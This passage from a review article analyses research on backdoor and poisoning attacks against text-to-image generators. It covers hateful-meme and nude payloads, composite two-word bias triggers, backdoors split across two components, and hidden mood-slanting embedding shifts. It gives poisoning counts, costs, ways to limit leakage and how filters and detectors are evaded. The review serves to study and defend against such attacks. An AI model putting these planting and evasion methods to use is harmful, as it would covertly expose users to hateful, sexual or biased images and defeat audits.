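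With the one dog picture, the FID for Happy Merchant fell from 91.9 to 49.4, which removed more than four-fifths of the increase over the clean model's 40.4. For the other three memes, the FID ended between 40.4 and 42.6.

This weakens the payload. Averaged over five runs with different dog pictures, the similarity to Happy Merchant fell by 10.92% for the "dog" prompt and by 5.39% for the "cat" prompt. The team calls the drop for "cat" slight, and the memes remained recognisable. But a drop of about 11% was enough to turn a hateful cartoon back into a dog, so a drop of about 5% is not trivial.

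An attacker can reduce that drawback by choosing a prompt that already suits the meme. For Pepe the Frog, Wu and colleagues tried "a photo of a cartoon frog". Five poisoned samples gave a score of 84.86%, compared with 49.32% for "dog". The FID was only 43.4 even without a clean picture, but a request for a cartoon dog still produced Pepe's red lips, so the payload can leak into neighbouring prompts even when the FID is modest. Adding one picture of a cartoon dog removed that leak too, and in the case of Happy Merchant it weakened the payload by only 1.66%.

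In exchange, the attacker can no longer choose prompts freely and loses much of the ability to target a particular community. But the tampering may be harder to recognise. A user who asks for a cartoon frog and gets Pepe has still received a cartoon frog, and could assume the model was trained on too many memes, much as a user might excuse a Starbucks logo on a coffee cup.

### Who would notice

A user who gets a caricature instead of a cat will see the error but, unlike a victim of the Cyrillic letter, can't fix it by retyping the prompt. Rewording the prompt does not help either. With Happy Merchant, "a photo of a cat", "an image of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" all scored between 80% and 82%.

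A user may notice that an image is wrong without recognising it as hateful. Wu and colleagues note that people outside the targeted group may find the cartoon harmless until they learn what it stands for. They also describe Pepe as an image with contested meanings. The study used no human raters, which avoided exposing people from the targeted groups to the images but left unmeasured how many of them would recognise the meme or be hurt by it.

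The service owner is in a worse position than the user, since the model behaves well on most of what the owner is likely to test. A large leak is easy to notice, for example when the FID more than doubles or a truck looks like an antisemitic cartoon. But once the attacker has added the clean picture, three of the four memes raise the FID by 2.2 or less. In the tests with better-suited prompts, one tampered model scored slightly better than the clean one (40.2 against 40.4), so an owner could not tell such small differences from chance.

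The owner could also generate and inspect pictures for a long list of everyday words. This would expose an attack on "cat" at once but would be less likely to expose one on "kippah". Similarly, after launch, an attack on a popular prompt would probably bring many complaints quickly, whereas an attack on a rarer prompt would reach fewer people, most of them in the targeted group. If an attack on "kippah" also spreads to conceptually similar prompts, people asking for other kinds of hat might report it first, though nobody has tested any of this.

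Further training does not reliably remove the payload. To imitate a company adapting a downloaded model, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a tampered copy on ten pictures of Lightning McQueen, the car from the film *Cars*. The model learned to draw the car, but its pictures for "cat" were still more than 75% similar to the Happy Merchant meme. They recommend that owners collect complaints and retrain the model with correct pictures for each affected prompt. This could work because the complaints would reveal the trigger, but only after someone has received the meme.

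### The test with sexual content

In a smaller experiment, the team replaced the meme with pictures of naked women and kept "a photo of a cat" as the trigger. The tampered model drew naked women for the cat prompt and normal dogs for the dog prompt. They published a few randomly chosen examples but no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

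The choice of model matters because the developers of Stable Diffusion v2 had filtered its training data for sexual content. Struppek and colleagues had warned that a backdoor in the text encoder fails if the model never learned the target concept. An attacker who fine-tunes the whole model can supply the missing images, so filtering the original training data offers less protection against this attack. Researchers later planted explicit and violent payloads in newer models.

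Stable Diffusion's built-in checker looks for nudity, so it has a fair chance of blocking nude images, but it was not designed to block hateful cartoons.

### How well filters catch hateful symbols

Wu and colleagues chose memes partly because filters handle them badly. They cite the built-in checker, which passes Pepe the Frog, and a classifier for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures. The classifier exceeds 90% accuracy on unsafe pictures overall, but reached only 44.19% on hateful memes. Memes are hard to classify because their meaning depends on who uses them and why.

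*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in a broader comparison, which tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models on about 10,000 real and generated pictures in 11 categories. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses unsafe pictures or flags safe ones, was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best but missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. People also find the task difficult, and the three annotators agreed only moderately on what was unsafe.

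Newer general-purpose models do much better on symbols in plain view. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 39 pictures of hate symbols, including swastikas and Happy Merchant. GPT-4V flagged 53.8% of them, and its successor GPT-4o flagged all 39. The researchers then used Stable Diffusion to hide the symbols in harmless scenes, where, for example, the outline of a ruined building forms the symbol when seen from a distance. GPT-4o flagged 3.2% of those images.

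In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) went on to study scenes in which animals or a toy character stand in for people, as rats did for Jews in Nazi propaganda. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised all 30 of the original hateful pictures with human figures, but only 73.9% of 4,370 pictures with the substitutes.

The table gives the share of hateful pictures that each detector flagged. A dash means that the team did not test that combination.

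| Detector | Plain hate symbols, Qu and colleagues | Symbols hidden in scenes, Qu and colleagues | Hateful scenes with people, Chu and colleagues | Hateful scenes with animals or a toy, Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | 23.1% | 3.6% | – | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0% | – |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 43.6% | 0.2% | – | – |
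| Q16 | 84.6% | 24.5% | 80% | 57.0% |
| LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks | – | – | 70% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 100% | 73.9% |

The results for plain pictures come from small sets, and OpenAI's 2.6% is one picture out of 39. Even so, the results differ so much between tools that a service's protection depends mainly on which one it uses. OpenAI's moderation service has no separate category for hateful pictures, according to Qu and colleagues, which may explain why it caught almost nothing. Amazon's Rekognition, another commercial service, also missed all 30 of the scenes with people. An owner who relied on either would probably let Wu's memes through. An owner who checked every picture with GPT-5.5, using a definition of hate, would probably stop most of them but would need an extra model call per picture. Nobody has tested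 these newer detectors on the output of a backdoored generator.

Even a strong model can miss hate that depends on irony. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares four vision-language models on hateful memes. One of them, Qwen2-7B, correctly described a meme about a family trip to Mexico but did not recognise its cruel joke. The symbols that Wu and colleagues used are easier to detect, because a detector only has to know them. But new symbols appear all the time, such as the inverted red triangle that Wu and colleagues mention, so an owner who keeps a list of forbidden memes has to keep adding to it.

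Filters could also miss pictures that mix a meme with the subject of the prompt. The weakly poisoned model in Wu's experiment drew cats with some of Pepe's features. Three of the five detectors that Chu and colleagues tested did worse on cats than on any other character, and LlavaGuard caught only 20.3% of the hateful pictures with cats. Unlike Wu's cats, those pictures showed whole hateful scenes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a partly learned payload might pass a filter that would stop a fully learned one.

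Extra processing steps can make detectors considerably better. Blurring a picture and raising its contrast, which brings out a hidden outline, increased GPT-4o's detection of hidden messages from about 3% to 70%. For the animal scenes, Chu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash to describe the picture, rewrite the description with people in place of the animals, and judge the rewritten text. This caught 92.7% of the hateful pictures in their test set and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. Each method suits one kind of disguise, so the owner has to know which kind to expect. The annotators who labelled the animal pictures had seen the human versions beforehand, so a viewer without that context might not recognise all of them as hateful.

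## 2024: demographic and political bias behind two-word triggers

In 2024, Naseh and colleagues planted several payloads in Stable Diffusion, including a bald president in a red tie, which even a filter that recognised every hateful symbol would pass. A user who asks for a president writing a letter still gets a president writing a letter. The attacker changes only details that the prompt left open, as Vice and colleagues did with their branded coffee. Here, though, most of those details concern the people in the picture, and they change only when the prompt contains two particular words.

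### Changing who is in the picture

The prompt "a president writing a letter" doesn't specify details such as hair, age, skin colour, clothing and the room. The attacker changes how often the model generates a particular look when a prompt contains one combination of words.

The team tested six payloads and grouped them as political, age, gender, racial and "item" bias. Several are mild stand-ins for more harmful payloads. One puts a yellow wall behind the president, which has no political meaning, and none involves a real politician or party. The team also shows examples of a boy in a Nike T-shirt and a sad student, but reports no bias rates for either.

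The racial payload makes the model depict doctors with dark skin more often. Naseh and colleagues count this as a harmful bias, but note that the same technique could make pictures of certain professions more representative. A developer could use it openly to correct the model, whereas an attacker uses it secretly and can choose any group and any profession.

### Why the trigger is a pair of words

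The attacker needs a trigger that users will type on their own, which rules out a Cyrillic letter, and that an auditor is unlikely to try, which rules out a single common word like "coffee". A pair of ordinary words, usually a noun with a verb or an adjective, is a compromise. Testing 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs and adjectives one at a time would take 2,000 prompts, but testing every noun with every verb or adjective would take a million, with several images generated for each.

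This is a composite trigger. Researchers had already used word combinations to trigger backdoors in language models, and Naseh and colleagues believe they were the first to do so in image generators.

If every president in the fine-tuning data is bald and wears a red tie, the model can learn to associate that look with "president" alone instead of with both trigger words together. The team therefore added two sets of clean samples, all with pictures that lacked the planted look. One set had captions with "president" but not "writing", and the other had captions with "writing" but not "president". In the combined data, only captions with both words are reliably paired with the bald man in the red tie.

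Adding more clean samples made the payload appear less often for prompts with only one trigger word. Raising the number of poisoned samples from 50 to 1,600 made it appear more often for both the pair and single words, though the rate for single words rose more slowly. An attacker therefore has to balance making the payload appear reliably for the pair against keeping it from appearing for single words. Wu and colleagues had found something similar with their hateful memes, where one correct picture of a dog stopped most of the spread.

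### Making the poisoned samples

The attacker needs hundreds of pictures that show both the triggers and the payload, and the web has very few. In LAION-400M, the team found 1,005 captions containing both "president" and "writing", but only one of the matching pictures showed a bald president in a red tie. Of 88 pictures of Einstein writing, none showed him in a top hat.

So the team generated the pictures instead. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short, varied prompts containing the triggers and the payload, then expanded each into the more detailed style that suits Midjourney, which drew the pictures. The team left the payload out of the captions and discarded image-caption pairs that failed the 0.3 similarity check.

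It is not clear whether the team applied this similarity check to the captions a curator would see. In the main text they trim the captions before checking them, but in the pseudo-code they check first. The average similarity was about 0.33 ± 0.03, so a small drop after trimming could push many pairs below the cut-off. An attacker could avoid this with little extra work by rechecking the trimmed pairs and discarding those that fail.

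Midjourney charged 2 to 3 cents per generation, so the roughly 500 generations needed for 400 usable pairs cost $10 to $15. GPT-4 added about $2.80. The total of roughly $13 to $18 covers only the poisoned pairs. It would about triple if the attacker also had to generate the 800 clean samples, and fine-tuning the model costs extra. A determined individual could still afford the attack.

### How often the bias appeared

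The team fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, XL and 2.0, on 400 poisoned and 400 clean samples for each of the two trigger words. They first generated 1,000 pictures from one simple prompt per payload, such as "a photo of a doctor reading a book". The payload appeared in 74.3% of the pictures for Einstein's top hat and in 100% for the dark-skinned doctor and the old Chinese person, and the average was about 94%.

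People write more varied prompts than that, so the team also wrote 300 test prompts for each payload, split equally between short, medium and long. Each model generated 20 pictures per prompt, or 6,000 in all, and the team used LLaVA, the vision-language judge, to check them for the payload. The last column below is the tampered model's rate divided by the clean model's.

| Trigger words | Payload | Version of Stable Diffusion | Clean model | Tampered model | Ratio |
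|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 2.0 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | XL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | XL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 |
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | XL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 2.0 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 2.0 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 |

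Naseh and colleagues state in the abstract of the October 2024 version that the biases increase "by 4-8×". Five of the six payloads fit that range if 3.7 is rounded up to 4. The exception is the old Chinese person, whose rate rose only 1.6-fold. The clean model already drew an old person 43.9% of the time, so even a rate of 100% would be only 2.3 times as high.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how many pictures changed. The top hat has a higher ratio than the dark-skinned doctor, but its rate rose by about 41 percentage points, compared with about 63 for the doctor. The result for age is the least certain, because it depended on LLaVA's classification of whether a person "looks old", and the team compared LLaVA's classifications with human judgments only for race and the hat.

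The payloads had little effect on unrelated prompts. On general test prompts without the trigger words, the rate rose by at most 1.9 percentage points. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, memes had spread from prompts about cats to prompts about trucks.

### One of the two words is often enough

The clean samples did not contain the payload completely. The team also tested prompts with only one of the trigger words and measured these rates:

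| Payload | First word alone, clean → tampered | Second word alone, clean → tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | doctor: 16.6% → 33.9% | reading: 9.8% → 31.1% |
| Old person | Chinese: 32.1% → 42.6% | eating: 23.1% → 29.8% |
| Female professor | professor: 14.7% → 59.7% | cinematic: 15.8% → 37.9% |
| Bald, with a red tie | president: 8.5% → 18.6% | writing: 0.3% → 1.0% |
| Yellow wall | president: 19.4% → 20.4% | writing: 20.4% → 22.9% |
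| Top hat | Einstein: 7.8% → 13.4% | writing: 5.4% → 6.4% |

The female professor backdoor depends little on the trigger word "cinematic". "Professor" alone produced a woman 59.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for both words together. One possible reason is that "cinematic" describes a style and has little to do with who is in the picture, so the model may not have learned to treat a cinematic professor as a separate case. Naseh and colleagues list this leak as a limitation and leave the question of which words make good triggers to later work.

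The leak weakens their argument that a defender must discover both words. They write that single-word triggers are easy to identify after generating a few images, and by that standard an auditor who tried "professor" would have a good chance of detecting the backdoor. In 20 pictures, the auditor would expect about 12 women from the tampered model and 3 from the clean one. The doctor payload leaks less, but each of its words alone at least doubles the rate, so a search through single words could still give the auditor a clue. The yellow wall barely leaks, so an auditor would probably have to find both words.

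A leak also helps an attacker who cares more about reach than secrecy, because more users see the payload.

### Hiding the samples in more data, and training again

Most of these figures come from fine-tuning on the attacker's own small dataset, which matches the case where an attacker publishes a tampered model. If an attacker instead uploads poisoned samples for a web crawler to collect, the rest of the training data dilutes them. The bias survived when the team mixed the 400 samples into 200,000 pairs, making them 0.2% of the data.

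In a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M, 400 poisoned pairs would be only one in a million, and keeping the share at 0.2% would take 800,000. At the team's prices, those would cost roughly $26,000 to $36,000, which a company or a government could easily afford. The attacker may need far fewer, though. Only 1,005 captions in LAION-400M mention both "president" and "writing", so 400 poisoned ones would make up over a quarter of the new total. The earlier Nightshade attack also exploits this scarcity. The team did not train on a dataset of that size, so it remains unclear whether the share of the whole dataset or the share of captions with the trigger words matters more.

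Further training on clean data weakened the bias but did not remove it. For the dark-skinned doctor and Einstein's top hat, the team trained the tampered model on another 5,000 to 50,000 clean pairs. The bias rate fell as they used more clean data, but even at 50,000 pairs it stayed above the clean model's. One likely reason is that general pictures rarely show a doctor reading, so the new data includes few examples that would correct the bias. Zhai and colleagues had seen similar persistence in their experiments with cats and dogs. A company could add varied pictures of doctors reading, but it would need to know the trigger first to see that they were needed.

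### The claim that the bias goes unnoticed

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) called the attack highly undetectable in *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors*, the first version of their paper. The version they presented at a security conference a year later is more careful. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the difficulty of detecting biased images "without knowing that bias in advance". It also leaves the "4-8×" figure out of the abstract and puts the cost at $10 to $15.

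One of the two arguments that users will not notice the bias is that the CLIP score barely changes. Across all six payloads, the score for prompts with both trigger words stayed within 0.1 of the clean model's score of about 20. But it was equally steady whether a payload raised the bias rate by 25 or 63 percentage points, so it cannot indicate which biases people would notice.

The second argument is that the attacker keeps the bias rate moderate. The rates in the varied test look moderate, at 47% to 81%, but the same attack produced rates of up to 100% for the short, simple prompts that many casual users would write. There is also little sign that the team tuned the rate to escape notice, since they used 400 poisoned samples for every payload and accepted whatever rate resulted.

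For the prompt "a photo of a president writing a letter", the payload, a bald man in a red tie, appeared 88.6% of the time. Image generators often return several pictures at once. If the pictures are independent, a user who generates four has about a 62% chance of seeing the payload in all of them. On varied prompts, where the payload appeared 64.6% of the time, the chance is about 17%.

Seeing the pattern is not the same as suspecting an attack. Other researchers, whom Naseh and colleagues cite, had found that DALL·E 3 mostly drew young white men, so a user who keeps getting bald presidents could reasonably blame the training data. This excuse is better for some payloads than for others:

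- The old Chinese person is probably the safest for the attacker, because more than four in ten of the clean model's pictures already looked that way.
- A run of female professors might look like a developer's attempt to correct a stereotype.
- Einstein in a top hat matches no stereotype, and a user would probably find it odd by the second or third picture.

These are guesses, since the team never asked anyone.

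Users may also fail to notice the payload because they rarely trigger it. To find test prompts, the team searched two public collections of image-generator prompts, one with millions of Midjourney prompts and the other with 14 million generated pictures. Prompts containing both trigger words were so scarce that the team had GPT-4 write all the test prompts. A trigger that almost nobody types is hard to detect but does little to influence the public. To gain more influence, an attacker would have to choose a more common pair of words, which an auditor testing likely prompts would reach sooner.

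It is also unknown whether such pictures change anyone's mind. Naseh and colleagues cite studies in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' views, but those people were composing text themselves, and the effect may not carry over to a red tie in the background of an image of something else.

### Looking for the bias when the trigger is known

In an appendix, the team considers how a defender might find the bias. They accept that the realistic case, in which the defender knows neither the triggers nor the payload, is too hard, and leave it for later research. Instead, they assume the defender already knows the two trigger words and wants to confirm that something is wrong.

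For the dark-skinned doctor and the top hat, the researchers wrote 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun. They ran these through the tampered and clean models and collected each picture's internal representation. A clustering algorithm sorted the representations into two groups. If the backdoor is active, the prompts with both words should mostly end up in one group.

| Payload | Model | Prompts with both words in group 1 | Prompts with both words in group 2 |
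|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | Tampered | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | Clean | 42.6% | 58.7% |
| Top hat | Tampered | 16.9% | 53.8% |
| Top hat | Clean | 39.2% | 37.9% |

The tampered models show a stronger tilt towards one group, but the evidence is weak. The clean model also tilts by 16 points for the doctor, presumably because a doctor who is reading looks different from one who is not. None of the rows adds up to 100%, and those for the top hat fall short by more than 20 points, which the team does not explain. The defender needs a clean model for comparison to judge whether a tilt is unusual.

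A defender who knew the triggers and had a clean model could generate pictures with both models and compare them by eye. Clustering might still help if the payload were too subtle to see, or if the defender had to check many suspected triggers automatically. It would show that something had changed but would not identify the change.

Removal has the same limitation, because existing methods can erase a concept from a model only if the defender names it first. Other researchers have since built tests for this kind of attack, including 17 scenarios in *AutoDebias* (2026) that use ordinary trigger words such as occupations and actions. All six of the team's payloads have something visible that a judge can check with a yes-or-no question. Huang, Jin and colleagues later planted biases that have no fixed visual feature, in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*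 (2025).

### A backdoor split between two components

Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, also made the payload depend on a combination, but of two model components instead of two words. The trigger can be a single ordinary word. Developers often assemble a generator from components that other people have published, such as a text encoder that handles the vocabulary of anime fans and a denoising network that produces images in the style of Midjourney. The attacker publishes both components, each containing half of the backdoor.

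The tampered encoder handles ordinary prompts normally. When a prompt contains the trigger, it outputs almost the usual embedding but with a hidden mark in one position. The attacker trains it to minimise

α · d(E′(triggered prompt), marked embedding) + (1 − α) · d(E′(ordinary prompt), E(ordinary prompt))

where E is the clean encoder, E′ is the tampered one, d is the distance between two embeddings, and α sets the balance. The attacker trains the denoising network separately, with a similar two-part objective, to draw the payload when it receives a marked embedding and to behave like the clean network otherwise.

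If a developer uses only one of the two tampered components, the payload should stay dormant. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a fixed cartoon picture as the payload and measured the output's similarity to it, where 1 means identical. The score was about 0.95 with both tampered components and 0.11 with the tampered denoising network and a clean encoder. For the tampered encoder with a clean denoising network, they show normal-looking examples but give no score. Requiring both components loses the attacker many potential victims, which the team accepts in exchange for control over who is affected.

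They then used the method for three payloads that could do real harm. For each payload, they generated 100 pictures and asked GPT-4o one question about each picture.

| Payload | Trigger | What GPT-4o had to judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White male doctors | "doctor" | Is the doctor white? | 97% |
| Violent or bloody scenes | "dog" | Does the picture contain bloody content? | 98% |
| Tesla logo | "electric car" | Does the car have a Tesla logo? | 94% |

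With 100 pictures each, the differences between these rates are too small to mean anything. The method works about equally well for racial bias, gore and advertising. Jiang and colleagues describe all three as stealthier than mismatched pictures because they are based on the prompt. That is plausible for the doctor. It is also plausible for the car, because Tesla is so closely associated with electric cars that a user might expect the logo. But anyone who asks for a dog and gets a bloody scene will see at once that something is wrong.

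The table also lacks the clean model's rates, which matters most for the doctors. When Naseh and colleagues tested a clean model with prompts that mentioned a doctor but not "reading", LLaVA found a dark-skinned person in only 16.6% of the pictures. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion and asked different questions, but many of the white doctors in the 97% would probably have appeared without the attack. GPT-4o also judged only whether the doctor was white, so the rate does not measure how often the doctor was male, as the payload also intended. For the Tesla logo, the clean model's examples show cars without logos, which suggests that more of the 94% is due to the attack.

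Automatic detectors had trouble with payloads that keep the content of the picture. The team tested two tools, T2IShield and UFID, on 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained the trigger. T2IShield checks whether one word dominates the model's attention, and UFID checks whether the pictures stay too similar when the prompt changes. Their F1 scores, out of 100, were between 87 and 98 when the payload was the fixed cartoon, but between 14 and 17 when it only changed the style to Van Gogh's. The team did not run the detectors on the doctor, gore or logo payloads. Changing skin colour or adding a small logo also leaves most of the picture unchanged, so these detectors would probably miss those payloads too.

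A third tool, ONION, deletes unusual words from a prompt before the model sees it. Even at its strictest setting, it removed an ordinary trigger word only 26% of the time and a Cyrillic letter 31% of the time, and it made the pictures for normal prompts noticeably worse.

Splitting the backdoor makes it harder to find when the components are inspected separately. A platform that tests an uploaded encoder with a standard denoising network should see normal pictures, even with the trigger in the prompt. A developer who combines both components can find the payload by testing the resulting generator, and might well try words such as "doctor", "dog" and "electric car".

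## 2024 to 2025: shifting mood, culture and religion across all prompts

The earlier payloads all had a feature that a person or an automatic judge could look for, such as a frog, a logo or a red tie. In April 2025, Huang and colleagues (not the team behind the Chow Chow attack) published an attack that makes pictures gloomier or more cheerful in ways that depend on the prompt, so its payload has no fixed feature. When the planted mood was negative, a girl holding a teddy bear frowned and looked away, a dog on a truck had drooping ears, and traffic on an orderly street became crowded and chaotic.

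The attack also has no trigger and slants pictures for every prompt. The team calls this kind of slant implicit bias, to distinguish it from explicit biases such as the dark skin and bald heads that Naseh and colleagues planted. They believe the method can also slant culture, religion and gender, and show example pictures for prompts such as "One person worships in a room." However, they measured only mood, so nobody knows how reliably it works for the others.

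### Turning a mood into numbers

The generator draws whatever the embedding describes, so an attacker who shifts the embedding can change the picture without editing the prompt or retraining the networks. Huang's team looked for a single shift that represents a mood and works for any prompt. They found it in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 200 neutral descriptions of everyday scenes with people, such as "A group of friends has a picnic in the park."
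2. GPT-4 rewrites each description by adding adjectives to the nouns. The negative version of the picnic is "A noisy group of unruly friends has a chaotic picnic in the untidy park."
3. The generator's text encoder turns both versions into embeddings. The attacker subtracts each neutral embedding from its slanted partner and averages the differences.

As a formula, this is

d = (1/N) · Σ (E(sᵢ) − E(nᵢ))

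where nᵢ is a neutral prompt, sᵢ is its slanted rewrite, E is the text encoder, N is the number of pairs and d is the resulting shift, which the team calls the bias direction.

The difference for one pair reflects both the mood and details of that scene. Averaging over many pairs cancels out most of the details and keeps what the pairs have in common. The team limited prompt changes to added adjectives for the same reason. When they let GPT-4 rewrite the prompts freely, it also changed the sentence structure, and the resulting shift could distort the pictures.

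In a toy example of the arithmetic, an embedding has only two numbers, the first for how tense the people look and the second for how bleak their surroundings are.

| Prompt | Neutral | Slanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends having a picnic | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |
| A man waiting for a bus | (1, 3) | (2, 6) | (1, 3) |

The average difference is (1.5, 2). If a user asks for a girl with a teddy bear, and the encoder represents this as (3, 1), adding the difference gives (4.5, 3). The generator draws a tenser girl in a much bleaker room. A real embedding in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 77 × 1,024 numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

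Adding the same shift to every prompt can change some pictures too much and others too little. The team therefore trained a small extra module that takes the embedding of the user's prompt, v, and returns a set of scaling factors, s(v). The generator then receives

v + s(v) ⊙ d

where ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers. In the toy example, the surroundings hardly matter in a portrait, so the module might return (1, 0.25). The shift becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the embedding (4.5, 1.5), which makes the girl just as tense as before but hardly changes the room. To train the module, the team used the same 200 pairs and minimised the gap between the scaled shift and each pair's own difference.

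This takes little preparation and no training pictures. With 50 pairs instead of 200, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time.

### How far the mood shifted

The team tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 COCO captions about people. They generated each picture with and without the attack from the same starting noise. They then asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether the second picture in each pair was more negative, more positive or similar in mood.

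In a control test, LLaVA compared pairs of untampered pictures. The pictures in each pair were apparently identical, since their similarity scores were exactly 1, but LLaVA still rated the second more negative in 14.4% of cases and more positive in 6.7%. These figures reflect LLaVA's errors, not how often a clean model draws gloomy or cheerful pictures.

The table compares the full attack with two simpler methods, one that uses the rewritten prompt directly and one that adds the average shift without the module. Structural similarity measures how closely the slanted picture matches the clean one in layout and pixels, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

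| Method | Intended mood | Pictures LLaVA judged to have shifted that way | CLIP score | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 14.4% negative, 6.7% positive | 0.3633 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten prompt | Negative | 89.1% | 0.3458 | 0.52 |
| Average shift | Negative | 82.2% | 0.3596 | 0.59 |
| Scaled shift | Negative | 80.2% | 0.3637 | 0.70 |
| Rewritten prompt | Positive | 98.0% | 0.3449 | 0.52 |
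| Average shift | Positive | 85.0% | 0.3581 | 0.58 |
| Scaled shift | Positive | 83.7% | 0.3602 | 0.60 |

Rewriting the prompt changed the mood most often but also changed the picture most, because the generator draws the untidy park and unruly friends that the new text describes. The scaled shift succeeded less often but kept more of the original picture. The module helped much more with the negative mood than with the positive one, where structural similarity rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

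The CLIP score barely changed, as with the earlier payloads. The FID didn't help detect the slant either, since it was 39.3 for the clean model, 39.1 for the negative slant and 39.5 for the positive one.

The attack sometimes shifted the mood in the wrong direction. With the negative slant, LLaVA rated 12.8% of the pictures more positive, about twice the share in the control. Some of these ratings may be wrong, since comparing moods is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about skin colour.

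### Animals, scenery and other generators

The shift came from scenes with people, but it also worked on other subjects. For prompts about animals, LLaVA rated 95.1% of the pictures as more negative, compared with 9.2% in the control. For natural scenes, the rate was 89.2%, compared with 8.1% in the control. Some changes were obvious. In one pair, according to LLaVA's description, a bus driving through the mountains became a bus on the back of a tow truck.

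The attack also worked on generators with different designs. The share of pictures judged more negative rose from 10.8% to 91.2% on MUSE and from about 8% to 65% on FLUX.

The effect was much weaker for people on Stable Diffusion XL. With the negative slant, LLaVA rated 35.1% of the pictures more negative, 33.4% more positive and 31.5% similar. The control results for this model also raise doubts about the judge, because LLaVA rated the second of two identical pictures more positive 46.9% of the time. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model tends to draw cheerful pictures. They may be right, but the result also suggests that LLaVA was partly rating the mood of the picture instead of comparing the two. The large effects on the other models are harder to explain this way, because they far exceed the errors in their controls.

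### What people noticed

Unlike the teams behind the earlier brand and word-pair payloads, Huang's team checked whether people noticed the change. They showed each of 24 participants 20 pairs of pictures, one clean and one slanted, in random order. They asked first which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, then which one better showed a particular mood.

| Method | Picked the slanted picture as the planted one | Picked the clean picture | Not sure |
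|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 57.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Average shift | 47.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Scaled shift | 35.8% | 35.7% | 28.5% |

For the full attack, participants could not tell which picture had been altered. But when asked about mood, they chose the altered picture as more negative 67.3% of the time and the clean one 8.9% of the time.

This is better evidence of stealth than a steady CLIP score, though the group was small and the team gives no margins of error. The test was harder for the attacker than normal use in one way, because participants saw the clean picture next to the slanted one, which a user never does. It was easier in another, because they judged one pair at a time, whereas a regular user might generate hundreds of pictures and notice that nobody in them smiles. If clean models tend to draw cheerful people, as the team believes, a cheerful slant would be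 easier to mistake for the model's normal style than a gloomy one.

### Different pictures for different users

Huang and colleagues describe how a provider could slant pictures for only some users, by adding the shift to requests from certain internet addresses and returning normal pictures to everyone else. In their example, users in developed countries get more positive pictures and users in developing countries get more negative ones for the same neutral prompts.

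A user in a targeted country is unlikely to detect the slant alone, because all of their pictures come from the slanted version. An auditor in a country the provider doesn't target gets pictures only from the clean model, so generating more of them doesn't help.

Two users in different countries could find the slant by comparing pictures. Some services let users fix the starting noise, and the same model should then return nearly the same picture to both. Going by the human study, if they compared ten such pairs for gloom, they would pick the targeted user's picture about seven times and the other user's about once. Without fixed starting noise, they would have to compare larger batches, and they would still need to think of comparing mood. One person could also run the test alone with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

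A difference between countries would give journalists or regulators a reason to ask the provider which version it runs in each country. It would not prove that the provider meant to manipulate anyone, because companies often test new versions on some of their users.

### An extra part in the files

The attack is much easier to find with access to the model's files. The module is an extra network after the text encoder, and the shift is a stored block of numbers. A standard copy of Stable Diffusion contains neither. An auditor who finds them can remove them to restore the clean model, which auditors usually lack for comparison.

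Huang's team expects attackers to introduce the module by the usual routes: an insider, a dishonest provider or a modified model shared online. Sharing the model online is the riskiest for the attacker, since anyone who downloads it can inspect it. An attacker could probably avoid adding a module by training the text encoder itself to produce shifted embeddings. But Stable Diffusion's encoders are public, so an auditor could compare the suspicious copy with the original.

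The team argues that the module is stealthier than having a language model rewrite each prompt, because staff could notice the calls to the language model. This is a fair point about a company's own engineers, but outsiders who only use the service would see neither the module nor the calls.

Existing methods for reducing bias did not stop the attack. One removes the directions of certain biased words from the embedding, but it lowered the negative rate only from 80.2% to 78.2%. Another, which alters the marker at the end of the prompt, left the rate at 79.6% and reduced the CLIP score to 0.139, meaning the pictures no longer matched their prompts. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to reduce biases a generator already has. A defender could in principle subtract a planted shift in the same way but would first have to know which mood or culture to look for.

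### Blending in a politician

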